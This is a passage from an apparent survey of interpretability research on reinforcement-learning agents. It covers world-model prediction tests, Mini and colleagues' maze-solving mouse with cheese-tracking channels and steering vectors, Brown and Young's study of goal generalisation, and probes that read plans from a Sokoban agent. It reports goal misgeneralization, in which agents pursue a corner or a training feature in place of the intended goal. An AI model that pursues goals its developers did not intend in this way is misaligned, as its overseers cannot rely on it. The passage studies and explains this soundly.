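A description of an imagined future predicts what will happen only as well as the world model behind it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested world models' predictions on three simple control tasks. They gave each model a starting point and a list of actions, had it predict the latent states, and compared these with the states its encoder produced from what really happened, scoring perfect agreement as 100%.

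In CartPole, where the agent swings up and balances a pole on a moving cart, DreamerV3 scored 95.2% ten steps ahead when it received exact state readings, but 63.8% when it learned from images. TD-MPC2, another agent with a world model, fell from 97.4% to 29.6%. Both agents could still do the task from images. Velocity was much harder than position to recover from the image-trained models' latent states, so a translation that correctly described where the pole is could still misstate how fast it is swinging.

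The researchers then removed TD-MPC2's learned policy, reward and value networks and planned using only its predicted latent states. The image-trained versions performed much worse in CartPole and on a pendulum task. The removed networks had been compensating for bad predictions, so the agent could succeed without accurately predicting the future. *Recovered or Memorized?* (2026) also altered TD-MPC2's latent states on a pendulum task, and could not establish that they faithfully captured the pendulum's dynamics.

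These results are consistent with Somniloquy's high scores, because Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used random actions across a wide range of situations, whereas Barker and Leonetti tested the agent's own plans in a familiar world. But people most need a forecast when the situation is unfamiliar, and the predictions may be worst there.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) studies robots that reason in words and distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which can be judged from the words and actions alone, from mechanistic faithfulness, which requires the words to be part of the process that produces the action. Somniloquy's sentences could meet only the behavioural standard, because the agent acts the same way whether or not anyone translates its plan. FOREWARN's descriptions affect which of six candidate plans the arm carries out, but not how its policy generated them.

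*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines methods that use one language model to describe another's activations. With Llama 3, the better method answered 64% of factual questions correctly, but so did the same model when it read the original text instead. A correct description may therefore come from the input or from the describing model's own knowledge rather than from the activations. FOREWARN's third row is a partial check, since accuracy was only 0.37 with the current image and planned movements. Somniloquy has no such comparison, and one would be especially useful because its worlds do not change.

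Another way to test a description is to rebuild the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic did this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One network describes an activation in words and a second reconstructs it from those words, recovering 60% to 80% of the variance. Šekrst and Geld (2026) object, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore also scores descriptions with an independent reconstructor, which could help reveal whether the original two networks had developed a code that only they could use.

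Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions of activations sometimes contain false details. They also ran a causal test. While the language model Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyme, the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, reconstructed activations from both versions, and used the difference to edit the model's activations. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time. A similar test for a robot would be to change "wood" to "stone" in the translated plan, convert the sentence back into a latent state, and check what the robot collects.

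None of the work on Director, Somniloquy or FOREWARN measured whether people could use the pictures or sentences. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) tested a different kind of picture with people in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*. They trained a DreamerV3 agent to make coffee in a modified version of Crafter, then removed, moved or blocked objects so that the agent failed or worked inefficiently. All 70 participants saw a video and four snapshots of each attempt, and 37 of them also saw, with each snapshot, a generated image of how the world should have looked for the agent to take the right action.

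Participants who saw the extra images were significantly better at identifying what had gone wrong. The agent had deliberately been trained on fixed layouts, so the images probably helped by showing where the missing or displaced object used to be. Participants diagnosed failures they had already watched, which is easier than predicting from a decoded goal what an agent will do next.

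## A maze agent in which researchers found and edited the goal location

Mini and colleagues studied an ordinary policy network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to solve mazes. It has no labelled dimensions, concept bottleneck or second network to translate its plans. Mini's team wanted to know whether they could find a goal in its activations, and whether changing those activations would send the agent somewhere else.

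### A mouse trained on cheese in one corner

The agent controls a mouse that starts at the bottom left of a randomly generated maze. The agent sees the whole maze as a 64 × 64 pixel image and has no memory. At each step the mouse can move in one of four directions or stay put. Reaching a piece of cheese earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode.

In Langosco and colleagues' first version, the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training. When they later placed it at random, the mouse ignored it and ran to the corner. They then trained more agents with the cheese somewhere inside a square region at the top right. Agents with a larger region did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but location still influenced them until the region was quite large. (One of the test environments in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* is a rebuilt version of this task, with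 the cheese in the top-left corner instead.)

Mini and colleagues mostly studied the agent trained with cheese in a 5 × 5 region. Its network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, and it trained on 100,000 mazes of up to 25 × 25 squares. The cheese could be in any open square of the region, so the agent had to learn something about cheese as well as the corner to earn its reward. When the cheese is outside the region, the agent goes to it in some mazes and to the corner in others, and occasionally it reaches neither.

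### Predicting the mouse's choice from the maze alone

The researchers first tried to predict the choice without looking inside the network. They ran the agent in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the training region and there was a decision square, the fork where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the corner.

The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, was right 82.4% of the time on mazes that were not used to fit it. It used the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese measured both in steps and in a straight line. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these distances was larger.

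The cheese's distance from the corner mattered most. Without it, accuracy fell to 75.9%, whereas dropping either of the other two features lowered it by less than one percentage point. The straight-line distance from the fork is an odd predictor, since walls make it a poor guide to the length of the walk. It was also the least consistent feature across 13 agents with training regions from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15. Its weight was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one, while the other two features had negative weights in all 13.

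Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, and that the context determines which one prevails. A person can predict the mouse's choice with 82.4% accuracy from distances measured on a picture of the maze, so reading the activations would have to give better predictions to be worthwhile. The paper does not test whether it does.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

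A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations, or 32,768 activations in all. A convolutional network computes each activation mainly from the corresponding part of the image, so each channel keeps the rough layout of the maze and a person can view it as a blurred map.

The researchers moved the cheese around and watched the maps. In 11 channels, the positive values moved with it. Channel 55, for example, had positive values at the cheese and negative ones elsewhere. The cheese is the only object in the maze, so these maps can't show whether the channels respond to cheese in particular or to any small yellow patch. (The maze agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) have goal objects that vary in colour and shape.)

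To check what the 11 channels contribute to behaviour, the researchers ran the network on one maze but replaced the channels' values with those from a second maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, this should change the mouse's behaviour only when the cheese is somewhere else in the second maze, and the mouse should then act as if the cheese had moved.

Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 40% is low partly because cheese in a new place can still lie down the same branch of the fork. The 11% means that the channels also carry some information unrelated to the cheese's location.

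The results were less encouraging in a second measurement, in which the researchers averaged the change in the mouse's action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes and compared the 11 channels with 11 others chosen at random.

| Channels replaced | Second maze has cheese in the same place | Second maze has cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
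| 11 randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when swapped with the cheese in a random place than with it in the same place, which supports the researchers' interpretation. But the same-place swap still caused 70% as much change as the random-place swap. Mini and colleagues admit that this result is weaker than they expected. They suggest that they may have picked channels that strongly influence behaviour in general, and that averaging over all squares can hide big changes at a few important ones.

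### Moving the goal by changing one number

The best-known result came from a much smaller edit, in which the researchers set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and left the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often walked to the part of the maze that matched the edited position, even when the real cheese was elsewhere. Sometimes it ignored the edit, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

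To measure this, they removed the cheese from the mazes, aimed the edit at each open square in turn, and calculated

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

where pᵢ is the probability that the mouse takes the ith correct step on the shortest path to the target and n is the number of steps. Taking the nth root lets them compare long paths with short ones. Averaged over all the open squares of 13 × 13 mazes, the result was 0.647 for the edit to channel 55. Editing all 11 channels, with a smaller value of +1.0 in each, raised it to 0.695.

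These figures are average probabilities per step, not success rates. If every step has a probability of 0.647, the mouse has a 1.3% chance of completing a ten-step path without a wrong move, and at 0.695 the chance is 2.6%. The mouse can recover from a wrong move, so it will arrive more often than that, but we can't tell how often from the averages. The averages should also be compared with those for the unedited mouse, which already heads for many of these squares on its way to the corner. On average, the edits raised the probability however far the target was from the mouse's usual route, though squares far from that route remained the hardest to reach. In a discussion of the first write-up, a member of Mini and colleagues' team guessed, without running the numbers, that edits would succeed about 50% of the time for the top-left corner and 14% for the bottom-right.

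Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that other parts of the network also track the cheese. That is probably right, but some of the gap may come from the crudeness of the edits. Real cheese produces a whole pattern of values in each channel, and the researchers imitated it with a single hand-tuned number per channel.

The 11 channels also differ in how editing them affects the mouse. Editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 influenced the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. Maps of channels 42 and 55 both show where the cheese is, so a person comparing them would have no reason to expect this difference.

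### The cheese vector

The researchers also used a method that doesn't require finding the right channel. They ran the network twice on the same maze with the mouse at its starting square, once with the cheese and once without it. They then subtracted one layer's activations without cheese from its activations with cheese to get the cheese vector, c. If the layer had only two activations, (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the cheese vector would be (1, 1). As the mouse moved through the maze, the researchers added αc to that layer's activations, where α is a number that scales the vector.

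With α = −1, this must reproduce the no-cheese activations at the starting square, so the result there is trivial. But the researchers used the same vector at every other square, where it isn't guaranteed to work.

In 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding random numbers of similar size made the mouse's movements incoherent, so subtracting the cheese vector did more than damage the network. However, adding the cheese vector, with α = +1, did not make the mouse seek the cheese more strongly.

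A cheese vector from one maze also works in another, but only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. This suggests that the vector represents "cheese at this spot" rather than a general attraction to cheese. Subtracting it would hide the cheese from the later layers. This would also explain why adding the vector failed, since a stronger signal would not help a network that already detects the cheese. In several mazes, subtracting the vector made the mouse behave exactly as if there were no cheese, but in others the mouse took a different path than it would have without cheese, so this explanation is incomplete.

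### The top-right vector

Turner, who supervised the project, described a second vector in a 2023 write-up. In many mazes, walls block off the extreme top-right corner, and the mouse is more strongly drawn to the top right when a path reaches that corner. Turner opened such a path, ran the network on the altered and original mazes, and took the difference between the activations.

Adding this top-right vector sent the mouse to the extreme corner in mazes where it normally stopped short. Subtracting it had almost no effect. The cheese vector had also worked in only one direction, and Turner had no explanation for this. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector made the mouse ignore the cheese and go to the corner.

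The top-right vector transfers between mazes more easily than the cheese vector, but not reliably. One maze's vector worked well in a second maze, but in a third it made the mouse go up and then right without quite reaching the corner. A vector from a very small maze drew the mouse to the centre of a large one, perhaps because the small maze's corner is near the middle of the full image. These are individual examples, and the paper gives no transfer rate.

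Turner also tried the cheese vector on the agents with other training regions. It worked on nearly all of them, so the method doesn't depend on a peculiarity of the one network the team examined closely. The 2 × 2 agent was a doubtful case because it rarely goes for the cheese. The 1 × 1 agent never goes out of its way for the cheese, so there was no cheese-seeking to remove.

### Cheese that the network represents and the mouse ignores

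A reader of the first write-up asked why the team treated channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation, when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. The team replied that any motivation must eventually consist of simple mechanical parts, and that a signal that attracts the mouse to a place is one such part. The reader was not convinced that this would be useful for more capable agents. If an agent makes complicated plans, changing one of its beliefs may have effects nobody can predict.

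The objection matters for reading the agent as well as for editing it. Channel 55 shows where the cheese is whether or not the mouse is going there. In the mazes with a decision square, even someone who read the location perfectly from the channel and predicted that the mouse would head for it would be right 71.4% of the time, the same as always guessing "cheese".

*Exploring shard-like behavior*, a 2024 forum post, studied the same network in a maze without inner walls. At every layer tested, simple probes could detect whether the maze contained cheese, with perfect accuracy at most layers and about 90% at the final policy layer. Yet the cheese changed the mouse's movements only when it was nearby. The cheese's effect on the later layers also faded once the mouse was about four squares away diagonally.

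With no cheese in the open maze, the mouse headed for the top right only when it was near an edge or corner, and it had no clear preference in the middle. A maze without walls is very different from anything in training, so this may reveal little about behavior in ordinary mazes, but "go to the top-right corner" seems to be only a rough description of what the agent learned. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe a similar tendency in a maze-solving network that kept moving towards the top right when the maze had no goal.

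### A channel whose meaning changes outside training

Some channels nearer the network's output are easier to connect with the mouse's next move. A 2023 forum post, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy*, compared two mazes that differ by one wall, so that the mouse has to go up to reach the cheese in one and right in the other. Channel 121 in the last convolutional layer responded very differently to the two mazes. In mazes like those in training, a total activation above 30 meant that the way to the cheese was almost certainly up. Channel 73 did the same for "right".

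The post then reports which way the mouse went at a decision square when channel 73 was high. With the cheese in its training region, the mouse went right 98% of the time, and the path to the cheese led right in 98% of mazes. With the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went right 98% of the time, but the path to the cheese led right in only 33% of mazes. In the remaining mazes, the path to the corner led right.

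A person who had studied the agent only in training mazes could reasonably have labelled this channel "the cheese is to the right". That label would be wrong in new mazes, although "the mouse will go right" would still be accurate. Many probes could be mislabelled in the same way, because someone has to name the feature using examples in which two features coincide.

To test whether channel 121 causes upward moves, the author set it to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40% before the change. The mouse seldom needs to go up in these mazes, so weakening any upward push should help. The result confirms that the channel influences the mouse's direction, but it doesn't show that the edit replaced the wrong goal with the right one. When the author set 16 important channels to zero at once, many of the mouse's movements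 changed, but it would still have gone to the cheese rather than the corner. The author takes this as a sign that the information is spread over many channels.

### When comparing activations finds nothing

The cheese vector was easy to compute because the researchers could add or remove the cheese. Some preferences don't correspond to a visible object that can be added or removed. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) trained agents in a small gridworld with an upper and a lower route to the goal, then tried to make them prefer one route by editing their activations.

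The researchers first used a standard method that averages the activations from runs along each route and adds the difference between the averages. The agents took the upper route with a probability of 0.43 without the edit and 0.41 with it. Two other, more elaborate methods that compare activations did little better, at 0.45 and 0.49.

Comparing activations between runs that take different routes fails because the agent chooses its route at a fork. Its network has no memory and receives the same observation there on every run, so its activations at the fork are the same whichever way it then goes. The activations differ after the fork only because the agent is in a different place, so there is no reason to expect that adding that difference at the fork would steer the agent toward either route.

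Poupart and colleagues' own method starts from actions. For each action in a recorded run, it calculates which small change in the activations h would make that action more likely, and weights the change by how well the rest of the run went:

v = average of (G − b) × ∇ₕ log π(a | o).

Here G is the reward from that point on, b is a baseline for comparison, and π(a | o) is the probability of action a given observation o. At the fork, the change that makes "up" more likely differs from the one that makes "down" more likely, even though the activations are identical. Adding a suitable multiple of v raised the probability of the upper route to 0.82. One recorded run along each route was enough to get the same result.

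This experiment used a different agent and task, so it doesn't contradict the maze results. It does show that the cheese-vector method is limited as a way to search for goals, because a researcher has to guess which visible feature matters before removing it. Policy gradient steering avoids that guess, but someone must specify the desired behaviour in advance, and the resulting vector comes with no description of what it represents. The method can help people redirect an agent whose goal they still can't identify.

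## Maze agents trained to reach one object and tested on others

Mini and colleagues searched a network for its goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young instead studied what 298 maze agents pursue by varying the objects around them one feature at a time and recording which ones they went to. They then built a small model that predicts an agent's choices from its training.

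### Mazes with two objects

Each agent is a convolutional network with 4.8 million parameters that takes a colour image of an 8 × 8 maze as input. During training, the maze contains a goal object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. The agent receives +1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for each step that does not reach it. The episode ends after 200 steps if the agent has not reached the object.

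The 12 goal objects combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). The researchers trained one agent on each object. They then copied every agent eight times and trained each copy further on a different red or black object, which added 96 agents. The other 190 agents trained with distractors, visible objects that had no effect on the reward.

Each test maze held two objects. The tests added one colour, green, and two shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. The researchers ran each agent for 100 episodes with every pair and recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither. Each agent therefore played 27,600 episodes, and all the agents together played more than eight million. Most of these agents never had to choose between a blue cross and a red ring in training, so their rewards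 had not favoured either one.

### From choices to scores

The researchers summarised each agent's choices with Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the probability that the agent reaches A rather than B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

A lead of 200 points corresponds to a probability of 76%. Reaching neither object counts as a third competitor. If an agent reaches A in 60 episodes, B in 30 and neither in 10, then A beats B 67% of the time, A beats "neither" 86% of the time, and B beats "neither" 75% of the time. The researchers set the score for "neither" to zero, so a negative score means that an object loses to "neither" more often than it wins.

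Scores can reproduce an agent's choices only if those choices are consistent. No set of scores would fit an agent that usually picked A over B, B over C and C over A. To check for consistency, Brown and Young fitted the scores on three quarters of each agent's pairs and predicted the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the more frequently chosen object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. The agents' choices were therefore mostly consistent, even in mazes quite unlike those they had trained in.

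This experiment counts whichever object the agent reaches first as its choice, but the agent may reach an object by accident. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, put an invisible object in a smaller maze, a trained agent stepped on it about 20% of the time on its way to the real goal. A low score can also reflect a lack of ability. The maze walls are black, for instance, so an agent may overlook a black object that it would otherwise go to. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, warn that behavioural tests can confuse an agent that does not pursue something with one that cannot reach it.

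### Shape, colour and earlier goals

The researchers measured each feature's influence by averaging the scores of all the objects that had it. Shape usually counted for more than colour. For example, the agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Crosses had the strongest influence and black had the weakest, probably because black does not distinguish an object from a wall.

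Someone who watched the first agent in training would call its goal "the red cross", which is correct there because the red cross is the only object and the agent goes to it. But when tested with other objects, an agent that responds mainly to shape may go to a blue cross rather than a red ring, and "red cross" then describes its goal poorly. The colour red was present whenever the agent earned its reward, much as the opponent's paddle was always level with the ball for the Pong agents.

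Earlier training goals also affected what agents valued. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds highly. The same pattern appeared across the two-stage agents, so a person can't predict what such an agent will pursue by knowing only its most recent training goal.

When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the new one. An agent trained first to reach a red object of another shape and then to reach a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of two such goals could therefore change the agent's preferences considerably. When the goals shared no feature, the order had no strong effect.

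### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method they call latent policy gradients. It gives each agent ten variables, w, and simulates how training changes them:

1. The program describes an object with a list φ of ten zeros and ones, one for each colour and shape. A red cross has a 1 for red and a 1 for cross.
2. It calculates the object's value, v = φ · Sw. The saliency matrix S is a 10 × 10 table that sets how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects the others.
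3. In a maze with objects a and b, the predicted probability of reaching a is e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
4. For each training stage, the program takes 100 steps of gradient ascent, which means it repeatedly moves w in the direction that most increases

J = p + τh(p).

Here p is the predicted probability of reaching the training goal, and h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) measures uncertainty, which is highest at p = ½. The second term stops the simulated agent from becoming perfect, and τ controls the strength of this effect. A second stage starts with the w from the first.

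When there is no distractor, the gradient is

(1 − τv) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ.

Sᵀφ is the only vector, so w moves along a straight line and stops when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ of 0.698 gives a final value of 1.43 and an 81% chance of reaching the goal.

The researchers fitted S, τ and a common starting value for w to the agents' recorded choices. All 298 agents share these 57 numbers, so two agents can differ in the model only if their training differed.

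### Two agents that both end on the red cross

Training on one object also changes the values of others. If training raises the value of goal φ by some amount, the value of another object φ′ changes by that amount multiplied by

(φ′ · SSᵀφ) / (φ · SSᵀφ).

The matrix SSᵀ lists the similarities between features. In the fitted model, the entry for cross with cross is 8.882, red with red is 4.516, and red with cross is −0.414. For a red cross, the denominator is therefore 8.882 + 4.516 − 2 × 0.414 = 12.570. The corresponding sums are 7.866 for a blue cross and 3.095 for a red ring. Red-cross training therefore raises the blue cross 63% as much as the red cross, and the red ring only 25% as much.

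The table shows what the fitted model predicts when an agent has to choose between a blue cross and a red ring, assuming each simulated stage runs until w stops changing.

| Training | Final value of red cross | Reaches blue cross | Reaches red ring | Reaches neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1.43 | 58% | 9% | 33% |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.43 | 20% | 37% | 43% |

Both simulated agents value the red cross equally but have opposite preferences between the other two objects, so a test with red crosses alone could not distinguish them. These predictions cover only a single pair, but they match the observed pattern in which a shared colour gains value while the new shape loses it.

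The reason is that red-diamond training has already made red objects attractive. By the start of the second stage, the value of the red cross has risen from −1.38 to −0.04, so it has only about half as far to rise as it would in an untrained agent. The cross shape therefore gains correspondingly less value. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone later added to the light.

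The equations also suggest that training with a distractor can make an agent more selective. The gradient's direction becomes Sᵀ[(1 − p_g)φ_g − p_dφ_d], where p_g and p_d are the probabilities of reaching the goal and the distractor. If the goal is a red cross and the distractor is a blue cross, the weight on red is 1 − p_g, the weight on blue is −p_d, and the weight on the cross shape is 1 − p_g − p_d, the probability of reaching neither object. Once the simulated agent reliably reaches one of the two crosses, the weight on shape is close to zero, so training mostly increases its preference for red over blue. As with moving the coin in CoinRun, someone has to think of the alternative goal to choose the right distractor.

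### Accuracy on new kinds of training

The researchers measured the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed and predicted choice probabilities, which is zero when the two match exactly. They compared the full method with a version that ignored the order of the stages, one that used only the last stage, and a baseline that gave every outcome the same probability.

| Method | Fitted and tested on all agents | Tested on held-out training histories | Fitted on one-stage training, tested on two-stage | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
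|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Order ignored | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The last two columns are the most informative because the method had to predict the effects of a kind of training it had not been fitted to. It did well in both, with at most about half the error of the equal-probability baseline. Leaving out the first stage made the predictions much worse, but ignoring the order of the stages made little difference. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but explain only a small part of the variation between agents, and that their model may not yet fully capture these effects.

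Some of the remaining error comes from the assumption that an object's value is the sum of a colour value and a shape value. When the researchers fitted a separate score to every object for each agent, the error was 0.092, compared with 0.125 when they fitted a separate score to every feature. An agent may therefore value a particular combination, such as a red cross, more or less than its colour and shape would suggest.

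The method predicted the more frequently chosen object in 87.71% of pairs, again excluding near-ties. The figure fell to 79.03% when the researchers removed episodes that ended at neither object. This second figure is more comparable to the Elo result of 89.73%, which also concerned only the choice between two objects. So a person would predict an agent's choices better from its behaviour with other pairs than from its training history, although the history is available before anyone runs the agent.

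### Colour channels and random seeds

Agents do not always favor shape over color. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding runs in which the red line blocked the way.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that shrinking the image for the agent made lines disappear about half the time, but gems only about 20% of the time. They redrew the objects so that both were always visible, but their first agent still preferred the yellow gem. They then trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why.

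The agents receive each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in the red and green grids and dark in the blue one, so an agent can find a yellow line using either red or green. An agent that relies on red has difficulty detecting a green line and goes to the yellow gem. An agent that relies on green can detect both objects and may choose the green line, which also has the same shape as the training object. On a black background, 100 agents that differed only in their random seed split roughly evenly between preferring a red line and preferring a green one. Although the training object was yellow, many of these agents were tracking only part of what people see as yellow.

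Of 512 agents trained with different random seeds to reach a white line, only one both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

This seriously limits latent policy gradients as a way to inspect an individual agent, because the method makes the same prediction for every agent with the same training history and would miss an exception like this one. Brown and Young trained only one agent per history. They argue that the many similar histories partly make up for this, which is reasonable for averages over features but does not help someone judging a particular agent.

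### Variables that belong to the researchers' model

Brown and Young chose the ten latent variables, and simulated how they would change, because this reproduces the agents' choices. They did not find the variables in any network, so the variables are not a latent goal in the sense of a vector that the agent holds. Changing one of them would change the prediction but have no effect on the agent.

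Even within the model, a single entry of w has no fixed meaning, because rotating w and applying the opposite rotation to S leaves every object's value the same, as in the example of the puck's coordinates. The researchers removed this ambiguity by setting every entry below the diagonal of S to zero, a convention that isn't based on any finding about the agents. A person can sensibly interpret the object values and the similarities in SSᵀ, but not individual entries of w.

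Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that all measures of goal-directedness show how well a formal model fits a system and do not reveal an objective property of it. They also point out that a goal can always be described more finely. An agent's choice between a blue cross and a red ring can count against "red cross" as a description of its goal, but it leaves open whether the agent seeks crosses in general or only crosses of a certain size. Looking inside the network might not identify the goal either. In one of their examples, a mouse learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow.

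There are also mathematical limits on what observers can infer from behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an agent that chooses the best action according to an internal model of the world. In its example, a medical AI has learned the true effects of two treatments, and patients then start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two internal models can both fit everything observed so far and still lead to different treatments for these patients. Observers can sometimes rule out an action, more easily when the new conditions were already common in the data. The maze agents may not plan with a world model, so the theorem does not apply to them directly, but the two simulated red-cross agents pose a similar problem for an observer.

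A model can choose consistently between outcomes without the same preferences guiding its other behaviour. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted scores to language models' choices between described outcomes and concluded that larger models have increasingly coherent values. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted similar scores to seven language models, and the scores predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their writing won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a high-scoring outcome only 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. When the models were simply urged to try hard, judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time.

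The maze scores are better supported because they are based on where the agents went, rather than on answers about hypothetical outcomes. Connecting the scores to what happens inside the agents' networks would take another experiment. Researchers could train a probe to predict each object's value from an agent's activations, then edit those activations and see whether the agent switches from the blue cross to the red ring.

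## Probes that read plans from a Sokoban agent and a language-model agent

Several teams have combined probes and edits to look for plans inside agents. They studied agents that learned the puzzle game Sokoban from rewards, sequence models that learned by imitating other agents, and a language model that they prompted to walk through mazes without training it on the task.

### How a probe works and what to compare it with

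Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an agent's activations reveal which way a box will move. A linear probe has one list of weights, w_k, for each possible answer k. It computes a score s_k = w_k · g for each answer from the activations g, and turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = e^(s_k) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …).

To train the probe, the researcher runs the agent, records its activations, and labels each recording with the right answer. The researcher then adjusts the probe's weights, leaving the agent unchanged, until the probe gives the right answers high probabilities.

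A probe can score well on new recordings even if the agent never computed the feature, because the activations may still contain a copy of the input and the probe may compute the feature from that. To check, researchers train another probe on the raw observation. If it scores just as well, the first probe's score is not evidence that the agent computed the feature. A stricter comparison uses a probe trained on the activations of a network with the same design but random weights. Even without training, such a network mixes information from different parts of an image, which can make a feature easier to extract.

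The robots that went for the wrong object showed that a network may not use what a probe can decode. Researchers can test this by editing the activations the probe relies on. If the agent then behaves as before, it does not use the direction the probe found, but it may still use the same information from elsewhere in the network. For example, suppose activations A and B both rise with a box's position, and the later layers use only A. A probe could predict the position perfectly from B, but editing B would not change the agent's behavior, because the later layers get the position from A.

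When an edit does change behaviour, researchers compare it with random changes of similar size, as Mini's team did with the cheese vector.

### Arrows on a Sokoban board

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an agent with no separate world model on 8 × 8 levels with four boxes and four targets. After 250 million training steps, the agent solved 97.3% of new levels. Its network has three layers, each of which keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, the network updates all three layers three times. The researchers call each update a tick.

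The researchers guessed that the agent would plan square by square and chose two concepts to probe for. The first is the direction the agent will be moving when it next steps onto a given square. The second is the direction in which it will push a box off that square. Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never, which means the agent won't do so.

The labels come from what the agent did later in the same game, so an accurate probe predicts the agent's behaviour rather than the correct solution. If the agent is about to make a mistake, the probe should show it.

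The agent never returns to most squares, so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. To avoid rewarding this, the researchers computed an F1 score for each of the five values,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

and averaged the five. P is the share of the probe's predictions of that value that are correct, and R is the share of true cases that it finds. A probe that always answered "never" would score about 0.9 for that value and 0 for the other four, for an average of about 0.18.

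The table gives the average scores. For the agent's activations, the ranges cover the three layers.

| What the probe received | Where the agent will step | Where boxes will move |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the raw board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| The agent's activations at one square | 0.80–0.86 | 0.87–0.93 |
| A 3 × 3 patch of the raw board | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| The agent's activations in a 3 × 3 patch | 0.88–0.90 | 0.94–0.95 |

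The agent's activations at a single square predict that square's future far better than the nine surrounding squares of the raw board do. But those nine squares are a weak baseline because they don't show the walls and boxes elsewhere on the board. The agent's network has already carried information across the board, and an untrained network would carry some of it too.

The study's closest substitute for an untrained network is a series of copies of the agent saved every million steps during early training. The researchers trained new probes on each copy, and the probes' scores rose quickly at first, then more slowly. Training therefore made the plan easier to read, although part of the rise may have come from the agent's behaviour becoming less erratic and so easier to predict.

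### Watching a plan form

Drawing the probe's predictions as arrows on the board lets a person see the whole plan at once. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the arrows usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow is missing or wrong.

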